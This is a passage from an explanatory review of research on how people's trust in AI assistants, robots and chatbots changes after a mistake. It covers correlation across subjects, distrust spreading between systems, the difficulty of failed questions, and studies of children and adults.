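Suppose, as a made-up example, that the general part of accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across all models and the specific part has one of 6. Then r is 144/(144 + 36), or 0.8. Among the leading assistants, the general part might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, while that of the specific part is still 6. For someone who knows they are using one of these assistants, r is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2. If trust in the AI on history falls by 8 points, trust in it on tax should fall by about 6 points for an unknown app and by less than 2 for a leading assistant.

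A mistake by an unfamiliar product is evidence about its general quality. Once that quality is well known, a mistake is mostly evidence about the product's reliability on the subject in question. General quality can become uncertain again, for instance when a company replaces the model behind a familiar name. A mistake soon after such a change should lower trust on other subjects more than the same mistake a month before it.

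People who favour domain-specific discounting often point out that AI systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. This unevenness lowers r only if the user can't predict it. Suppose three assistants score 95, 90 and 85 on history and 75, 70 and 65 on tax. Each is 20 points worse at tax, and a user who knows this has a reason to start with less trust on tax. But the correlation between the two subjects is perfect, so a user who discovers that an assistant is five points worse at history than expected should lower their estimate for tax by five points as well.

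In the experiment with three tasks, Biswas and colleagues chose accuracy levels of 30%, 60% and 90% partly because, on published benchmarks, models had done poorly at detecting grammatical errors and comparatively well at answering questions about pictures. Someone who knew this could have started each task with a different level of trust and still let surprising results on one task change their trust in the AI on the others.

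School subjects may also be a poor way to divide up what an AI does. An assistant that gets an obscure date wrong may be just as likely to get the tax threshold for a particular year wrong, because both answers depend on recalling a detail that may have appeared only rarely in its training data. The same assistant may be very reliable at summarising a history article the user has pasted in. For this kind of mistake, r is probably higher between recalling history facts and recalling tax facts than between recalling history facts and summarising a history article. If so, the user who found the Suez slip should be more careful with every unsupported figure on the tax form, but has little reason to doubt the assistant's summary of a document they supplied.

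### Distrust of other AI systems

Distrust can also spread to AI systems that had nothing to do with the mistake. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of this in government services, with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had done the calculation, which was true, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

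On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the other algorithm an average score of 5.32 and the other person 4.84. The result was similar for a sample matched to the American population, with a story about social security payments, and for people who worked or had trained in technology, with a story about false accusations of fraud.

Everyone in these comparisons had read about a failure, so we can't tell from the ratings alone how much it changed their minds. They might already have expected more mistakes from algorithms than from officials. In a further study, the researchers tried to address this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong. The ratings still differed, at 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person, and the difference was no smaller among people who did better on a 16-question quiz about AI.

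Longoni and colleagues think distrust spreads further between algorithms than between people because AI systems seem more alike. Participants rated algorithms that do this kind of work as more similar to one another than people who do it, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failure. The best evidence is an experiment in which the researchers told some participants that the systems had little in common. Among them, distrust spread no further between algorithms than between people.

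In four experiments, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*) also found that people generalise more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They instead attribute this to people seeing AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. That would explain why someone expects the same system to err again. It explains distrust of another system only if people also assume that the other system is prone to the same error, which again relies on the idea that AI systems are alike.

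Distrust can spread after bad behaviour as well as wrong answers. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more suspicious of AI systems in general, more so than people who saw a human behave the same way. Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

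Whether such generalising is reasonable depends on how alike the systems are. It was probably a mistake for the benefit calculations. As Longoni and colleagues point out, government agencies build their own systems or buy them from different companies, so a fault in Arkansas's system is weak evidence of a fault in Kentucky's. Chatbots have more in common, because many products run on the same underlying model and even competing models learn from much of the same text.

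Different models often give the same wrong answer. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* reports that, in a comparison of more than 350 models, models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers more often than weaker ones did. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a convincing wrong option will attract models that have nothing else in common. Whatever the cause, a user who compares the models' answers won't catch the errors they share.

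A second assistant is a weaker check than it seems, because the two may tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each assistant gets one question in ten wrong. If their mistakes were independent and each wrong answer were picked at random from three, about one in 240 of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. About one in 29 of their shared answers would then be wrong. Agreement would still be good evidence, but a shared answer would be about eight times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their mistakes were independent.

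This overlap concerns particular questions, so it should affect trust mainly on those questions. A user who catches one assistant giving 1859 for the opening of the Suez Canal should suspect that a rival will give the same date. For the rival's answers on unrelated subjects, such as the date of a treaty, the correlation rule applies again, with r now relating the accuracy of the two systems. For someone who has never used a chatbot before, r should be fairly high, because a first mistake by one is evidence about what chatbots in general can do. Someone who has checked hundreds of the rival's answers should hardly change their estimate of its accuracy.

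## Whether failing an easy question says more than failing a hard one

The correlation rule gives every mistake in a subject the same weight, whereas teachers consider how hard the question was. A mathematics teacher worries more about a pupil who gets 7 × 8 wrong than about one who gets a calculus problem wrong, because good pupils rarely forget their multiplication tables but often struggle with calculus. Many people judge AI systems in the same way. Whether this is justified depends on how far people and AI find the same questions hard.

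### Ability and difficulty

Designers of school tests often use models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. One of the simplest is

p = A / (A + D)

where A is the pupil's ability and D is the question's difficulty, both positive numbers. The chance of a right answer, p, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. When the two are equal, it is one half.

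Suppose a strong pupil has an ability of 36 and a weak pupil an ability of 4. The table shows how often each would fail an easy question (difficulty 1) and a hard question (difficulty 36).

| Question | Strong pupil fails | Weak pupil fails | Weak pupil's rate divided by strong pupil's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 20% | 7.4 |
| Hard | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |

A teacher has a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak. On a question with a difficulty of 4, a strong pupil is right 90% of the time and a weak one 50%. The teacher's trust, meaning the probability that the pupil will answer such a question correctly, therefore starts at 0.70. It falls to 0.64 if the pupil fails a hard question, and to 0.55 if the pupil fails an easy one. A right answer raises trust more when the question is hard, to 0.83 compared with 0.72 for the easy question.

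For an easy mistake to be more diagnostic, it isn't enough that success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Suppose both pupils failed 3% of easy questions through carelessness. A mistake on an easy question would then tell the teacher nothing about which pupil this was, while a mistake on a hard one still would. The weak pupil's failure rate, divided by the strong pupil's, also has to grow as questions get easier. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, include this condition in what they call the Ability Model. (Their paper prints the inequality for failures the wrong way round, but their predictions need the version given here.)

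They propose that people apply this model to AI but judge difficulty partly or wholly by human standards, which they call human projection:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the user knows exactly which questions are hard for the AI. If λ is 1, the user goes entirely by which questions are hard for people, and will misjudge the AI's mistakes wherever the two kinds of difficulty differ.

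Projecting human difficulty onto an AI can make people too lenient as well as too harsh. Few people know when the Suez Canal opened, so a neighbour who wrongly says 1859 loses little credibility. But many texts give the right year, so a good assistant should rarely get it wrong. The mistake is therefore stronger evidence of unreliability in an assistant than in a neighbour.

### ChatGPT on school mathematics

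To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty was a poor guide to an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult could solve. That model is long out of date, but the experiment is about how people reacted to its scores.

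The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results. On average, these people expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. Another 222 people predicted the results of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the problems got harder.

About 810 people then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and estimated the chance again. The answer they saw was either right or wrong, and the problem it answered came from either the easiest or the hardest tenth. The researchers' estimates imply that, among the 425 people who saw a wrong answer, a mistake on an easy problem lowered trust by about five points more than a mistake on a hard one. A right answer to a hard problem raised trust by about 13 points more than a right answer to an easy one.

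People did treat mistakes on easy problems as worse, but the extra penalty was modest, about half the size of the one they applied to other people. The design may have made it look smaller than it is. People always had to estimate the chances of success on a hard problem, and they may also reason directly from one hard problem to another. If so, a mistake on a hard problem would have lowered their estimate partly because that problem resembled the one they were judging.

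It is less clear that these people reasoned badly. Dreyfuss and Raux compare them with someone who ignores how hard the problems are for humans. That would have been right for this model on these problems, but participants had no way of knowing it. Someone who has never seen an AI's results can reasonably guess that a problem most people fail will be harder for an AI too. A user also can't tell from one model's results how diagnostic an easy mistake is, because that depends on how often better and worse AI systems make such mistakes.

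### All or nothing

A user who thinks of ability as one scale will also infer too much from an AI's successes. If the AI beats people at hard problems, the user will conclude that its ability is higher than theirs and expect it to beat them at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI ends up using it for every task or for none, even when using it for only the hard or only the easy tasks would work best.

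To test this, 117 participants chose whether to give each of 30 grade-school and 30 high-school problems to a random person or to an AI, then saw whether the answer was right. The AI was right 66% of the time on both kinds of problem. People were right 78% of the time on the grade-school problems and 23% on the high-school ones. Participants then made a final choice for ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2.

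Half the participants saw an AI named Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" that the instructions described without any reference to a human being. More participants gave everything to the AI with Morgan (34%) than with the black box (15%), and fewer made the best choice (55% compared with 73%).

A neutral presentation may therefore help people notice that an AI's strengths differ from a person's. By the end, participants' estimates for the two kinds of problem were correlated in the other group but not in the black-box group. However, the black-box presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start. The difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but its size is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants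 also over-adopted the AI less with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often, perhaps because many of them misjudged which problems were hard for people.

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

A mistake can also look worse because no sensible person would make it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers. When it goes wrong, it usually gives good advice about something the parent didn't ask about.

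The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which users asked the same question and got equally useless answers. They asked other parents to estimate how likely a reasonable human was to misread the question in the same way. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a human could more easily make the installation mistake.

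In the experiment, 905 people who were parents of children under 18, or hoped or expected to become parents, each read three helpful chatbot conversations and then two useless ones. Half of them saw useless answers based on more reasonable misreadings, and the rest saw less reasonable ones. Rated trust fell 75% more in the group that saw the less reasonable misreadings, and estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more.

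At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the stranger mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) used it, compared with 3.3% of the second (about 15). Because so few people used it, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

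Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an overreaction, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and its measure of similarity between texts isn't the one people use. A parent who knew how Dewey worked would have little reason to care how human its mistakes looked. But a parent who didn't know might reasonably suspect that a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food is worse at matching questions in general. Dewey's good overall record doesn't rule that out. Testing it would require comparing several chatbots to see whether the poorer ones make a larger share of strange mistakes.

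Strange mistakes are at least easy for the user to catch. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice on baby food will ignore it at once, but may believe an answer about car seats that is slightly wrong. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot should therefore often worry more about plausible mistakes than strange ones.

### Easy and hard diagrams

A later experiment found that mistakes on easy tasks did not clearly reduce reliance on an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it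 succeeded, so a higher bid suggests more confidence in the tool.

More mistakes led to lower bids, with averages of $0.27 after one, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid $0.23 on average after easy mistakes and $0.25 after hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Easy mistakes may still have lowered bids by about three cents more than hard ones, which is roughly as much as two additional mistakes did.

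Differences in study design may explain much of the conflict between Anthis and colleagues' findings and those of Dreyfuss and Raux. Dreyfuss and Raux showed each participant one answer, to either an easy problem or a hard one. Anthis and colleagues showed everyone attempts at the same ten diagrams, so anyone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. In the ability model, those successes raise trust while the failures on simple diagrams lower it.

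With the formula p = A / (A + D), the two effects cancel exactly. The strong pupil in the example has a 1.4% chance of failing the easy question and passing the hard one, and the weak pupil has a 2% chance. Their chances of passing the easy question and failing the hard one are 49% and 72%. Either way, the weak pupil is 1.48 times as likely to produce the result, so the teacher should end with the same trust, 0.66. Under this formula, only the number of right answers matters for a fixed set of questions. The effects may not cancel exactly in other versions of the model, but in all of them success on hard questions makes up for at least some of the damage from easy mistakes. People who projected human difficulty onto the tool could therefore have made almost the same bids in both groups. In the parenting experiment, by contrast, both groups saw the same three successes, so nothing offset the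 stranger mistakes.

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people care how clearly they can see where a tool fails. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. In their experiment, the failures all fell at one end of the range, so participants could easily learn the pattern. The researchers expect failures with no visible pattern to reduce reliance more, and propose an experiment to test this.

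The tasks may also have differed too little in difficulty. When Dreyfuss and Raux showed ChatGPT failing at easy or hard problems, the easy ones were problems that adults failed about 9% of the time, and the hard ones 77%. Here, even the complex diagrams had only seven boxes. Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five mistakes on easy tasks bid less than those who saw five on hard tasks. This result came from an exploratory analysis of small groups, but it would make sense if people who follow the news about AI already expect it to fail at simple things.

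People's ratings of how useful AI is to them fell 0.09 points more after easy mistakes than after hard ones, a statistically significant difference. The questions were about AI in general, such as whether it makes the participant more productive, so the answers don't show what people thought of this particular tool. Easy mistakes may slightly damage AI's reputation without changing what people will pay to use it.

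### From one answer to another

How much a mistake matters also depends on which other questions people think it bears on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). As Dreyfuss and Raux describe the results, people generalised from one of a model's answers only to some other subjects. An answer in mathematics, for example, changed how well people expected the model to do in physics but not in literature.

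The ability model would predict this if people think skill in mathematics goes with skill in physics more than with skill in literature. It is also an application of the correlation rule, with values of r that people have learned from other people. Vafa and colleagues found that the resulting predictions can be inaccurate, especially for larger models. So users can't necessarily foresee a stronger model's failures, and a user who has watched it do well on one task may rely on it for another where it does badly.

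### Simple questions in late 2026

The best AI models now answer most simple questions correctly but are not completely consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related variants.

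On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. A stricter measure required a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly on repeated attempts, and the same five models did this for 86% of families on average. Given several attempts, though, they succeeded at least once in every family, so their failures were mostly due to inconsistency on questions they could sometimes answer.

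The mistakes clustered in certain families. Two attempts at each of four variants require eight right answers in a row. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would manage this only 78% of the time, but the actual figure was 86%. A user who sees a silly mistake should therefore expect more trouble with similar questions and correspondingly less with others.

These percentages overstate how often people will see silly mistakes in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. They had begun by collecting widely shared social media posts about elementary AI errors, which are also a selected sample because people rarely share correct answers to easy questions. A mistake that a user encounters in ordinary work is therefore better evidence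 about an assistant than a more embarrassing one that spread online.

Simple questions also distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Twelve models consistently passed between 18.6% and 92.4% of families, although each could pass nearly every family at least once when given several attempts. Repeated failure on simple questions is therefore a sign of a weaker model, as it is of a weaker pupil. But even the best models make some of these mistakes, so a single mistake is much weaker evidence.

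### Mistakes in images and in text

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). The 73% is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions included an image. Even allowing for that, models were at least about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it included an image. More time to reason also helped them much less with images than with text.

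Suppose, with made-up figures, that a leading assistant miscounts objects in 6% of pictures and a weaker one in 18%, while the leading one gets 1% of simple text questions wrong and the weaker one 10%. A user who thinks an unfamiliar product is 80% likely to be a leading assistant should lower that to 57% after a miscount, or to 29% after a wrong answer to a simple text question. The wrong text answer is stronger evidence that the assistant is a weaker one because good assistants so rarely get these questions wrong.

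If the user already knows that the product is one of the leading assistants, a mistake on either an easy or a hard question is weak evidence about its general quality. After a silly mistake in text, such as miscounting the letters in a word, the user has reason to ask again with more reasoning switched on and to try a close variant of the question. If the assistant keeps failing, the user should stop relying on it for that kind of question, but has little reason to doubt its help with a harder problem of a different kind.

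If an assistant misreads an image, the user should check other counts, positions and small details it takes from pictures, even if it has just solved a difficult problem in text. More reasoning is less likely to help here, but the user can type the relevant details into the question so that the assistant doesn't have to read them from the image. An assistant that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may still give sound advice on a tax form, but if the user sends a photograph of the form, they should check that the assistant has read the figures correctly.

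## How children treat robots and voice assistants that err

In most of the experiments on children so far, the informant who made mistakes was a person. Even a three-year-old has long experience of people, who joke, forget things and correct themselves, but may never have encountered a talking robot. A robot's mistake could therefore affect the child's trust differently than a person's would.

Researchers began by repeating the two-informant experiment with machines. In a study described in The Psychologist, two robots that differed only in colour named familiar objects for a woman in a video. One got names such as "hairbrush" and "teddy bear" right, and the other got every name wrong. Preschoolers were willing to learn new words from the accurate robot but not from the inaccurate one.

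### Four right answers, then four wrong ones

Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, came closer to testing a single mistake, because their informant first built up a good record. They tested 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults, who played an online word game with a partner on video, either a small humanoid robot called Nao or a young woman called Anne. In each of eight rounds, players saw an unfamiliar object and three invented names for it. The partner chose a name, the player chose one, and the game then showed which was right. A player who ignored the partner would choose the same name about a third of the time.

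The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. It reacted the same way to every mistake in a game. Some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some also said "I am so sorry", and others pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". There were six groups of 28 children and six groups of 28 adults.

In the first round, before the partner had shown any knowledge, 61% of the children and 81% of the adults followed the partner. The robot and the woman were followed about equally often. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among the six groups after each mistake. The last column gives the Beta model's predictions from the weak prior that fit the children in Ronfard and Lane's sticker game.

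| Mistakes seen, after four right answers | Children who followed | Adults who followed | Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 57% to 68% | 75% to 96% | 78% |
| Two | 7% to 43% | 39% to 64% | 67% |
| Three | 11% to 25% | 32% to 46% | 58% |

After one mistake, most players in every group still followed the partner. Some probably stopped because of the mistake, since between 68% and 100% had followed the partner in the later rounds before it. But the researchers' main analysis treated the rounds before and after the first mistake separately, so it didn't test the size of that drop. The steep drop came after the second mistake, among both children and adults.

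The Beta model does not predict this pattern, because it assumes that the partner's accuracy is fixed. Suppose instead that the partner has a 2% chance of developing a permanent fault before each round, and that it is right 95% of the time before the fault and 10% of the time afterward. After four right answers, trust in the next one should be 0.93. A first mistake should lower trust only to 0.69, because it may be a slip, but a second in a row should lower it to 0.19. Players who reasoned this way would have been right about the game, since the partner never recovered.

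Older children trusted the partner less than younger ones did, even while it was still right. They were also less likely to follow a partner that had made one mistake and admitted it without apologising. Between the first five rounds and the last three, the share of choices that followed the partner fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and by 33 among adults. The fall among four- and five-year-olds did not differ significantly from that in either group. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have just started school take a word game more seriously because they are learning to read and teachers are assessing them.

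The adults may also have cared less about winning. Although they recognised that the woman who had said "ha ha I told you the wrong one" meant harm, 54% of them still followed her after two mistakes, compared with 7% of the children. The adults played alone through a website that recruits people for studies, while the children had an experimenter with them on a video call. The researchers acknowledge that the adults may have been less engaged.

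The robot that apologised kept the older children's trust longer than the woman who apologised in the same words. Flanagan and colleagues think children may hear a person's apology as good manners and a robot's as sincere, because they don't expect a machine to apologise. But the robot was playing a recording and was wrong again in the next round, so its apology was no reason to expect better answers. The finding is also uncertain, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and the odds that an older child followed the apologetic robot could have been anywhere from 1.1 to 10 times the odds for the apologetic woman.

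### Winning trust back

In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) tested whether a partner could regain children's trust after making mistakes. Ninety-four Italian children aged three, five, seven and nine played a guessing game in person, once with a Nao robot and once with an adult. The partner guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, and then the child guessed. The partner was right until the child had followed its guess three times in a row, then wrong until the child had gone against its guess three times in a row, and then right again. If a child hadn't reached three in a row within ten rounds, the next phase began anyway.

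Children took about 1.2 rounds longer to start following their partner again than to start following at first. The delay was similar for the robot and the adult, and it was short considering that the children had just seen at least three mistakes. However, the children saw the result of every guess their partner made, including the guesses they ignored. A child who has stopped asking a chatbot would not see such results.

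The partner in this game, either an adult or a robot, could not see the doll and was only guessing. Children who better understood that someone can hold a false belief tended to trust both partners less, perhaps because they realised the partners were guessing. When the researchers adjusted for that understanding, three-year-olds trusted the adult more than the robot, and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more.

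### Young children's patience with people

Other studies have also found that younger children are more patient with people than with robots. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched either a Nao robot or a woman name familiar objects, accurately or inaccurately, and then name unfamiliar ones. *Robots vs. humans* (2023), the university's account of the study, adds that the woman copied the robot's movements. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions, to reduce the pressure on the child to agree with the informant.

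Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the robot or the woman had named things inaccurately, the younger half (under about four years and seven months) trusted the robot less than the woman, while the older half distrusted both alike.

Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found much the same with 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was just over four. Each child learned from a voice assistant, a robot or a person that had been either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted the voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had been inaccurate, but they generally trusted people, even those who had been wrong.

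These children weren't necessarily biased against machines. They may have applied the same rule to people and robots, but been stricter with robots because they knew people better. Suppose a child expects both to name objects correctly 80% of the time, but this prior carries the weight of 20 past answers for people and only two for robots. After four wrong names, the child's trust should fall to 0.67 for a person and 0.27 for a robot. After four right names, it should rise to 0.83 for the person and 0.93 for the robot, a much smaller gap that a study of this size could easily miss.

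This doesn't explain why the older children in Singapore stopped making allowances for the woman. Li and Yow think that younger children rely more on who the informant is, and older children on how accurate it has been. An older child may have learned that having known mostly truthful adults is little reason to trust a particular stranger who calls a ball a book. Similarly, Shafto and colleagues' model of trust in people gave three-year-olds a firmer prior than four-year-olds.

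Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018. Children who now talk to a voice assistant every day may have firmer expectations of machines, so they might forgive a machine's mistake more readily than the children in that study did.

### Choosing between a robot and a person

*When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (Stower, Kappas and Sommer, 2024) seems to contradict these results, because the children tested favoured a robot over a human. In the study, 111 children aged three to six watched online videos in which a robot and a human named objects. For some children both were accurate, and for others only the robot or only the human was. The children preferred whichever informant had been accurate, and when both had been, they leaned towards the robot. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that this preference for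 the robot was stronger among younger children.

Differences in study design explain most of the conflict. Li and Yow found a difference between the robot and the woman only when the informant had been inaccurate, and Stower and colleagues had no group in which both informants were inaccurate. The children in Stower and colleagues' study also had to choose between two informants, so even a slight liking for the robot could decide the choice. They tended to choose the robot as a friend and as someone to tell a secret to. In Li and Yow's Singapore study, a child with one accurate informant had no other to choose. Young children could therefore favour a robot while it is right and still stop trusting it sooner than they would stop trusting a person when it is wrong.

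Some disagreement remains. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found that three-year-olds hesitated to side with an accurate robot over an inaccurate human, while five-year-olds sided with the robot. The informants communicated without words, and the robots showed few signs of having minds, which may have made them less appealing to the younger children. The result comes from a conference poster and is preliminary.

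Children in Stower and colleagues' study also tended to say that the inaccurate human, but not the inaccurate robot, was doing things on purpose. Preschoolers sometimes excuse a person who lacked the facts, and they may excuse a robot because its mistakes weren't deliberate, even though a faulty robot will probably make more mistakes.

### Whether children notice a chatbot's mistake

Outside the laboratory, children often have to notice a machine's mistakes without help. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recounts a New York Times report about eighth graders who were researching prophets for a school assignment. An AI-powered internet search returned the claim that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts. The students wrote this down without noticing the mistake, so it could not lower their trust.

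Earlier work that Dangol and colleagues review suggests that children's ability to notice a chatbot's mistakes depends heavily on what they already know. Children who know a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily catch ChatGPT's mistakes on those subjects. On unfamiliar subjects, children can accept a wrong answer because it is neatly formatted and its steps seem plausible.

Dangol and colleagues used visual puzzles with 21 children aged six to eleven at a summer camp, because mistakes in such puzzles are easy to see. Each puzzle showed pairs of coloured grids, and the child had to work out the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The children then watched OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, try the same puzzle. Even children who could not yet read fluently quickly saw when its grid was wrong.

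One group of children had just solved a puzzle and predicted that the AI would solve it too, because "It was easy." Like adults, they judged how hard the puzzle would be for the AI by how hard it was for them. They burst out laughing when it failed. An eight-year-old who had seen the AI fail nine times predicted that it might solve the tenth puzzle "faster but incorrectly", yet she and her partner were still astonished by its next wrong answer. The children kept playing, and in a second session they typed hints to help the AI. They enjoyed beating it and didn't need its answers, so their enthusiasm is not evidence that they still trusted it.

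Younger children seem to have more trouble than older ones catching written mistakes. In Bakhtiari and Girouard's *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, children aged seven to fourteen read statements by a pair of chatbots, doctors or other adults and said which of the two had made an error. Younger children identified it less often. The results are preliminary, with 149 of a planned 288 responses, and the errors were grammatical, so the task tested careful reading more than the ability to catch false facts.

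Noticing false statements may also teach children to check more. Scientific American describes research in which children who had seen more false claims spent longer checking a new claim about aliens and looked for more evidence before accepting it, while those who had seen few did little checking. Checking more would be a better response to a chatbot's mistake than ignoring it or refusing all further answers.

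### Children who build their own chatbots

Children can also draw the wrong lesson from a mistake they notice. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 children and teenagers built chatbots. The software replaced some replies with plausible but wrong ones, without telling the children, whenever another AI model rated a child's instructions unclear or incoherent. It stopped once the instructions improved.

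After seeing many mistakes, one middle-school student added a rule telling the chatbot to always double-check its information. The student thought the rule helped a lot because the chatbot's displayed reasoning now mentioned double-checking. The rule may well have reduced the mistakes, but perhaps only because clearer instructions stopped the software from inserting them. A student who expected the same rule to work as well on an ordinary chatbot would trust its answers too much.

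The workshops also revealed a problem with asking children whether they trust a chatbot. Middle-school students built 34 hobby chatbots, ten of which gave deliberately incorrect or nonsensical answers. One student built a science bot and a bot meant to be wrong, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. This student could keep rating a bot as trustworthy after any number of wrong answers, even without believing any of them.

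The two youngest groups, aged seven to thirteen, set their chatbots to sound more confident than high-school students did, while the high-school students made theirs more open about their limits. If younger children think a confident tone means a chatbot is reliable, they may be slower to suspect a mistake stated confidently. However, the groups attended different kinds of workshop, so the difference may not be due to age.

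### Giving up after one error

Children sometimes stop using an AI tool after a single error, even when it is helping them learn, according to Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*. They cite earlier work for this claim and don't test it; their study developed a trust questionnaire for children. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, more than half the children in every group followed the partner after its first mistake. But they had no other source, and the game continued whether or not they trusted the partner. Researchers could test the claim by giving children a homework assistant, inserting one mistake they are sure to notice, and counting how many use it again the next day.

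None of the robot experiments resembles a child seeing a present-day AI assistant make a single mistake. Most used informants that were wrong several times, and even Flanagan and colleagues measured the effect of a single mistake in only one round. The robots also followed scripts, so children could not question an answer or ask for a source the way they can with a present-day assistant.

Nearly all the informants also named objects, and children may judge a machine's other answers differently. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, tested children aged six to nine with robots that had made no mistakes. On factual questions, the children trusted a robot that could think and remember over one that had feelings, but they did not do so on social questions. A wrong name for an object might therefore matter less to a child who wants advice about a quarrel with a friend.

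The mistakes also came much earlier than they usually would with a good assistant. The partner in Flanagan and colleagues' study went wrong after four right answers, whereas a child who uses an assistant for spelling may get hundreds of right answers before the first wrong one. Under the Beta model, that mistake should hardly lower the child's trust in the assistant's spelling. But after so many right answers, the child may have stopped checking and so may not notice the mistake.

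## Evidence that adults overreact to an AI's mistake

Many researchers think adults give up on useful machines too quickly after seeing them make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives at work 20 minutes late. Most drivers would forgive themselves, but if a GPS had made the error, many would hesitate to use it again. The researchers use "algorithm aversion" to mean choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, which can be any formula or rule for making forecasts from data.

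Some loss of trust after a mistake is usually reasonable, so to show that people overreact, an experiment needs a benchmark for how far trust should fall or what people should choose. The duration of the loss also matters, because a user who avoids an assistant for an afternoon loses much less than one who never opens it again.

### Betting on a statistical model

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants in a university laboratory played a business school's admissions officer. They read eight facts about a former student, such as test scores and the quality of the interview, and predicted the student's percentile among classmates. A statistical model predicted the percentile from the same facts.

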